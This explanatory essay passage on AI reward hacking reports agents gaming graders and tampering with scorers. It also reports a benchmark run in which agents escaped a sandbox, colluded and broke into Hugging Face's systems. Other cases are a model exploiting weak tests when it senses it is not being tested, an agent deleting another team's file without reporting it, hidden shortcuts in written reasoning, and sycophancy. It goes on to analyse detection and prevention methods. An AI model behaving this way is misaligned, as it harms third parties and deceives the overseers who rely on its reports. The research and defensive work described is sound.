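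By late 2026 the best models cheated much less often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes safety results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the percentage of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and more detail on the method.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
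|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Gray Swan counts other behaviour besides tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. This is much like the hypothetical robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room, except that the agent had a chance to find out whose file it was.

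The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be noise, and they appear between models from the same period. A capable agent therefore doesn't have to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash does. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them directly. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself.

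Small differences near the top mean less. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The average also does not show whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent runs is about 55 per cent.

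A model may cheat less because it recognises that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Fable 5.2 in a coding environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the figure to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

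peralice admits that these results are quick and tentative, and they come from one environment. The blunt added line tests how the model responds to being told about a benchmark, not whether it would have spotted one unaided. But peralice's other results give reason not to trust any single score. On peralice's own broader benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although the two were tied in Gray Swan's results. After reading some of the records, peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2. In fact the model had misreported the numbers its code used, and peralice had initially believed its account.

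So a falling rate shows that developers can reduce the kinds of cheating that a benchmark contains and its graders can recognise. It is weaker evidence about long or unusual tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work that the company gave to some of its own staff. The staff saw failures that none of the tests before deployment had caught, and OpenAI paused access until it had written new tests.

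### Flattery and goblins

One of the clearest failures in a product was a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, though it involved no code. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 as an update to the model that was then standard in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

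In a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval is an imperfect proxy for usefulness because people approve of answers that agree with them as well as answers that are useful. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

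Before the release, the model had done well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' doubts. The trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, which was what the model had learned to achieve.

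MIRI describes a stranger, less harmful case in which one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to otherwise similar answers. The models trained with it began to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, which picked up the same pointless habit.

Nobody knows how common such failures are in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted them and labelled 217, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. It rated nearly four-fifths of all the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. The reports are unverified, and users rarely post about an agent that did its job. The lists of game-playing agents have the same weakness.

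### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must find and use a weakness in a given program, and prove it by retrieving a secret answer. The agents were meant to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

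According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), published on 21 July, the models got out onto the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the benchmark. Hugging Face had published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days earlier, before it knew whose agents they were. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

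In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but the agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless ones. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

The scoring gave the agents little reason to stop. If honest work has no chance of success and stopping earns nothing, a shortcut with any chance of passing scores better on average. A driving reward makes the same sort of mistake if an agent that is sure to crash still does better by driving than by staying parked. The scoring was not the only cause, since some agents given the same benchmark declined to take part in the attack.

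OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident and illustrates it with the circling boat, but the comparison is only partly right. Most of the agents that kept going had already obtained the correct answer to their task through an easier shortcut. If a test score counts as reward, taking that shortcut fits the definition of reward hacking, because the answer would earn credit without demonstrating the skill that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

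The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear example of reward hacking because, by OpenAI's account, it did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents had read about the benchmark online and concluded that its scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents kept trying to satisfy it for days. A boat that received no reward for circling would soon stop, whereas these agents acted on what they had read and inferred about the scorer. Reward-seeking therefore describes their behaviour better than reward hacking does.

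The attack was also partly an attempt at tampering. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

Clear reward hacking had already occurred during training. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original through a flaw in the testing system, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI found that training reinforced such attempts to probe the surrounding systems, and that they became more frequent, in a run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the attack. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what happened in July. Nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to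 see whether it would still attack, so the evidence for a causal link is weaker than in Anthropic's study, though it points in the same direction.

The conditions were unusual. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, so a customer was much less likely to see this behaviour. But the agents did real damage to the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a customer, even though the task was only an exercise. The sandbox, which Krakovna and colleagues had contrasted with the real world, was itself real-world software with faults that the agents could find.

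### What the models know that the boat did not

Anyone who has debugged a game would recognise much of this. People assumed that a kernel's output came from the kernel, or that a user's approval meant the answer was useful, and training or search found cases where the assumption was false. Closing one loophole can also move the behaviour to another, as it did in Punch's search for carbon structures. Under Kouremetis's stricter prompts, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

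Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet text can amplify the old failures. Some of the evidence supports them. The hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing only by long trial and error, whereas o3 could use general knowledge of programming to attack a scorer. The ExploitGym agents could also share their discoveries, so what one agent found became available to hundreds of others within the same week. But the best models in Gray Swan's test cheated at low rates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater ability always brings more cheating.

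A language model can also write that a shortcut is unwanted. METR found that models that had cheated showed awareness that users did not want them to cheat, and disavowed such strategies when asked. In the July incident, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then weighed this against reaching a solution. Others called the activity clearly unethical and left.

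Such sentences are imperfect evidence of why an agent acted. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often does not match its final action, and penalising that reasoning may remove the words without changing the behaviour. But the sentences do rule out the explanation that the agent did not know what the user wanted. The CoastRunners agent did lack that knowledge, because its designers had never told it that the point was to finish the race and it had no other way of knowing. A better reward would have given it that information. A model that can already describe what the user wants needs a reward that makes it act on that knowledge.

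This also weakens the argument that a reward-hacking agent breaks no rule it was given. In July, one agent wrote that its instructions covered only the assigned target and that it should not harm anyone's real systems. It paused, but when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it treated the message as authorisation.

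## Trials of detection and prevention

Developers have tried many ways to stop agents from exploiting faults. Some correct the fault. Others only make it harder to find or reduce the reward for using it, so they may fail if an agent searches more effectively. A few make the misbehaviour harder to detect but no less common.

### Checking the physics

Suppose a simulated four-legged robot weighing 20 kg earns reward for speed. After training, it accelerates from rest to 8 metres per second in two seconds, using a rapid shuffle that no engineer has seen before. The shuffle could be a real discovery or an exploit of the simulator's physics, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

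An energy audit compares the energy the robot gained with the work its motors did. At 8 metres per second, it has ½ × 20 × 8² = 640 joules of kinetic energy, ignoring the separate motion of its legs. The simulator can add up the motors' work at each time step (torque × joint speed × Δt), along with the energy lost to friction and damping. In a sound simulation,

motor work − losses = change in the robot's energy

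A robot's 640-joule gain in energy is accounted for if its motors did 900 joules of work and it lost 260 joules. If the motors did only 250 joules of work and the robot lost 60, then 450 joules of the gain have no source.

A momentum audit checks whether external forces can account for the robot's change in momentum. The robot gained 160 kg·m/s in two seconds, so the ground must have pushed it forward with an average force of 80 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the ground can supply up to 0.8 × 196 = 157 newtons. The shuffle would pass this audit even if it exploited an over-stiff contact, because the false energy arrives through a push from the floor. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes would fail, since they gained momentum without touching the ground.

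The engineer can also rerun the policy with a smaller time step, while letting it choose actions as often as before. Integration errors shrink with the time step, so any speed the policy gains from them should fall too. Tiny differences at a contact can alter a whole run, so the comparison has to use averages over many runs. To test for faults that do not depend on the time step, the engineer can rerun the policy in a second physics engine that computes contacts differently.

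Finally, motor power limits the robot's speed. If its motors can deliver at most 500 watts, they can do at most 1,000 joules of work in two seconds, so the speed cannot exceed √(2 × 1,000/20) = 10 metres per second. The table gives invented results for both explanations of the shuffle.

| Check | Skilled gait | Physics exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy with no source | 0 joules | 450 joules |
| Average push from the ground | 80 newtons (possible) | 80 newtons (possible) |
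| Speed with time steps of 4, 2 and 1 ms | 8.0, 7.9, 7.9 m/s | 8.0, 5.2, 3.1 m/s |
| Speed in a second engine | 7.3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Speed below the 10 m/s bound | Yes | Yes |

The energy audit and the smaller time step give the clearest evidence. A poor result in the second physics engine is harder to interpret, because a skilled but delicate gait might also fail there if the friction were slightly different. A good result is not conclusive either, because both engines can share a false assumption, such as a floor that never gives way, and the robot could still fail on a soft mat.

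Such an audit would have caught the programs that Feldt evolved to stop aircraft. Stopping a 15-tonne aircraft from 70 metres per second within 100 metres takes an average force of about 370,000 newtons, and the simulator recorded zero. The audit would also have caught a less obvious fault, such as a recorded force of half the true value.

These checks take little computation compared with training. A time step a tenth as long makes each run take about ten times as much computation, but the engineer needs perhaps a hundred runs, while training may take millions. The checks locate a fault without changing the policy. A programmer can then repair the fault permanently, although the search may find another, as Punch's search for carbon structures did.

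Checks for physically impossible behaviour do not catch behaviour that is possible but pointless, such as the circling boat or the car stopped on the ramp. Those cases require correcting the reward. Where the fault is a bonus for progress, potential-based shaping is one way to do this.

### Training in many simulators

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass or motor strength, from one training episode to the next, so the policy has to achieve a high average return across the different settings. Designers usually use it to prepare a robot for conditions they can't measure exactly, but it can also reduce the return from a physics exploit.

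Randomising the simulator is a weak defence against a fault that can yield unlimited reward, such as the one that accelerated the simulated cheetah. Suppose a sound gait earns 100 points in every version of the simulator. An exploit earns 1,000 points when the floor's stiffness falls within a narrow band, which happens in 5 per cent of episodes, and 20 points otherwise. The exploit averages 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 20 = 69 points, so training should favour the sound gait. But if the exploit earned more than 1,620 points when it worked, it would have the higher average.

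A policy with memory can also defeat randomisation. If the robot can sense how stiff the floor is from its first few steps, it can use the exploit where possible and walk normally otherwise, averaging 145 points. Randomisation does not fix a fault that every version shares, such as the movement rule that allowed box surfing.

Ha and Schmidhuber's imitation of Doom allows an unusually direct test of a related method. They trained controllers at several temperatures, or levels of randomness, then tried each one in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 2,100.

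| Temperature | In the imitation | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers that scored highest in the imitation did worst in the real game. Adding randomness to the imitation lowered scores there and raised them in the real game, until the imitation became so erratic that the controller learned less from it. Results varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of more than 500 steps at the best randomness setting, 1.15. The main drawback is that nobody could have picked this setting from the imitation alone. Finding it required trials in the real environment, which are easy to run for Doom but expensive for a robot and dangerous for a patient.

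Domain randomisation limits how much an agent can exploit a simulator fault, but does not remove the fault. The designer also has to guess which settings to vary, and may overlook something, such as the soft gym mat on which the humanoid robot TOCABI fell.

### Penalising uncertainty

Designers can estimate where a learned simulator is unreliable by training several networks on the same recordings and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The policy then trains on a reduced reward,

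r_penalised = r − λu

where u is the disagreement and λ (lambda) sets how heavily it counts.

Suppose five networks predict the speed that a robot will reach after each of two movements. For an ordinary step they predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 metres per second. For an odd twist they predict 9, 1, 4, 12 and −1. The twist has the higher average, 5.0 against 2.0, so an agent trained on the average would learn to twist. The standard deviations are about 4.9 for the twist and 0.06 for the step, so subtracting λ standard deviations from each average, with λ = 1, gives the twist 0.1 and the step 1.9.

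The same idea would have changed some of the sepsis recommendations. For the group that included the heart-surgery patient, a cautious program could compare the lowest survival rates reasonably consistent with the records. At 95 per cent confidence, these are about 61 per cent for the treatment the policy recommended, which only six patients had received, and 88 per cent for the usual treatment. The program would therefore recommend the usual treatment.

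With this caution, a rare treatment that really is better would also lose the comparison. The policy would never recommend it, so the records would never contain more cases of it, and someone would have to test it in a trial.

The penalty also works only if the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. Networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and then u is too small. The penalty also does not help when the recordings come from a faulty source. The networks that planned the cheetah's cartwheels had learned MuJoCo's bug from experience, so their predictions could match and still be useless for controlling a real robot. Medical records that omit how ill the patients were pose the same problem, because even thousands of them can make the wrong treatment look best.

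### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit exploitation is to penalise the agent for departing from a policy that people already trust, such as ordinary human driving. The agent then maximises

proxy return − λ × distance from the trusted policy

The result depends on how the designer measures the distance between the two policies. Most methods compare how likely each policy is to take each action in the situations the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy visits each situation.

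An invented version of the car on the ramp shows why this matters. In any given second, a trusted driver waiting for a gap in traffic stays put with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise moves off. A policy that exploits the average-speed reward always stays put. The two hardly differ in any one second. By the χ² measure described in the section on theory, the distance between their actions is 1/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11.

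After a minute, the trusted driver has a 0.9⁶⁰ chance, or about 0.2 per cent, of still being on the ramp, while the exploiting policy is certain to be there. Comparing where the two cars are at that moment gives a χ² of about 555. Many small departures have led to a situation that the trusted driver almost never meets, and the penalty is large only if the designer compares situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the flawed proxies in traffic, epidemic and insulin-dosing tasks. With a penalty of suitable strength, this training improved on the trusted policy in all three. The improvement was about three-quarters of that from training on the true reward in the traffic task, four-fifths in the insulin task and 4 per cent in the epidemic task.

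However, the reward is as flawed as before, and halving the penalty brought reward hacking back in the traffic and epidemic tasks. A designer who could not measure the true reward would have trouble knowing how close the policy was to hacking the reward again. A heavier penalty is safer, but it keeps the agent closer to what people already do and would discourage a brilliant new strategy as much as a harmful one.

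### Detectors and their false alarms

A developer can look for misbehaviour after training instead of restraining the agent during it. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that score how differently an unknown policy acts from a trusted one. They measured each detector by the chance that it would score a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, which is 50 per cent for guessing.

On the epidemic proxy that left out political cost, a detector based on the average distance between the policies' actions scored 45 per cent, while one based on the range of distances scored 88 per cent. On the ramp car rewarded for average speed, they scored 53 and 71 per cent. The average did better on two traffic proxies with wrong weights, scoring 81 and 89 per cent against 76 and 74 per cent for the range. No detector was reliably best, so a designer would need examples of the failure to know which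 to use. The samples were also small, with the 88 per cent figure coming from 13 policies. These detectors compare actions, not situations, which may be why the average did so badly on the ramp car.

A much larger study gives higher figures, but they should be read with care. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, by Shihab, Akter and Sharma, first appeared in July 2025 as a study of 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Six automatic detectors looked for six categories of reward hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3 per cent of them contained hacking. On the labelled episodes, 78.4 per cent of the detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the real cases (recall).

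The remaining 13,091 episodes were labelled by the detectors, not by experts, so the 23.7 per cent rate of hacking in the full set partly depends on the detectors' own output. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and base their claims about accuracy on the expert-labelled episodes, not on the large number given in the study's first version.

The January 2026 revision has a new title and describes a different method, the stress test. This changes something that should not matter, such as the formatting of an answer or a detail that a physics bug depends on, and checks whether the score falls. Rerunning a gait with a smaller time step is one example. The revision's abstract gives the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes instead of the 15,247, and adds 1,200 cases from language models, with a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent. For reinforcement learning, the precision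 and recall match those of the six detectors to the decimal. Two different methods are unlikely to produce identical figures by chance, so the revision should not count as independent confirmation of the first result.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If 21.3 per cent of 1,000 episodes contained hacking, these detectors would catch 174 of the 213 cases and raise about 48 false alarms. At 1 per cent, they would catch about 8 of 10 cases and raise about 60 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be correct, and someone would still have to examine every alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising precision to 85–90 per cent would lower recall to 65–70 per cent.

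The researchers also tried several remedies together, including rebalanced rewards and constraints on behaviour. Hacking fell by 54.6 per cent and performance by 9.1 per cent, but they expect a worse trade-off in real products, where agents may learn to evade the detectors. In a separate experiment of 600 runs, they varied the reward itself. Hacking was 31.2 per cent lower when rewards matched the true objective more closely, the largest effect of any factor they varied, and 18.7 per cent lower when rewards were more frequent. Both experiments took place in simulation with a known true objective, which designers usually lack.

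Language models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes reward hacking harder to detect. Traps set by peralice caught Claude Fable 5.2 much less often than other models. peralice also asked it to make some code run faster, an ordinary programming task that happened to have a weak scorer. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the function that the scorer timed, and tailored the code to the test's inputs. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in avoiding recognisable traps. A developer who relied on such traps would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

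### Penalties that teach concealment

Adding a working detector's output to the reward makes that output another proxy. The model can then raise its reward either by behaving better or by avoiding detection.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but much of it was a change in what the model wrote rather than in what it did. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

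The Google case was one accident in one run, but a controlled experiment published the same month found a similar effect without any penalty on reasoning. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on an arithmetic game in which it has to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target. With the integers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is correct.

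The model returns its answer as a short program, along with the program that tests it. It earns full reward if the answer passes the returned test, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each integer may appear only once, or changing the problem to an easier one. Ward and colleagues deliberately made the monitor catch every replaced test but miss all other cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7 per cent of attempts.

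Without a remedy, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. When it was penalised each time the monitor raised an alarm, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule about integers in about 26 per cent of attempts. The monitor did not detect these deletions, so a developer using only this monitor would have seen cheating fall to zero. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

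A penalty can still be worth having, since cheating in 26 per cent of cases is better than cheating in most of them. But it is risky to trust the monitor's count after the model has trained against it. A check that plays no part in the reward, like the second test program that Ward and colleagues kept back, would have revealed the remaining cheating.

### Changing what cheating teaches

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model rewarded for cheating on code went on to sabotage safety research. This suggested that developers could also aim to stop cheating from affecting a model's other behaviour, which may be possible even if they cannot prevent every case.

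One method, inoculation prompting, permits the model to cheat during training and withdraws that permission afterwards. The idea is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to disregard what people want, whereas one that cheats with permission learns only that it may cheat when told so. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced other misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment, while strict warnings against hacking led to far more of this misbehaviour. The model still found the hacks despite the warnings, so training rewarded it for breaking an explicit rule.

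Giving the model permission to exploit a fault in the task is easy, but the fault remains and the model still learns to exploit it. In related work, Anthropic also found that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakened the protection.

Ward and colleagues tried to remove the cheating itself. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of new parameters to the model, both active while it attempts the task. When the monitor flags an attempt, the learning algorithm updates only the first set. Otherwise, it updates both. After training, the researchers delete the first set and keep the second.

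The reward doesn't depend on whether the monitor detects cheating, so the model gains nothing by switching to a form of cheating that the monitor misses. It can keep replacing the test, and the habit builds up in a sacrificial set of parameters that is later deleted. In the arithmetic game, the full model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the sacrificial set was deleted, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training.

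Deleting parameters did not stop the cheating by itself. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, though it did as well as GRAFT in a variant where only half the problems allowed cheating.

GRAFT also worked in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor recognised every such word except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to write "indeed" every time, but training with GRAFT did not. However, to keep the model good at the intended tasks, the researchers had to bring back a penalty for flagged answers, which they applied only to attempts made with the sacrificial set switched off.

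The method also requires training the model without its sacrificial set, so that it works properly after the deletion. In the arithmetic game, the researchers did this on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat, and a developer may not have enough suitable problems. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, add that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. If a monitor missed the most common form of cheating, that form could develop in the parameters that the researchers keep.

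GRAFT leaves the faulty reward in place, so a model trained on the same task without GRAFT would learn to cheat again. In the arithmetic game, scoring each answer with a test that the model cannot edit would fix the reward completely. Ward and colleagues had such a test but deliberately kept it out of training, because nobody has one for many real tasks.
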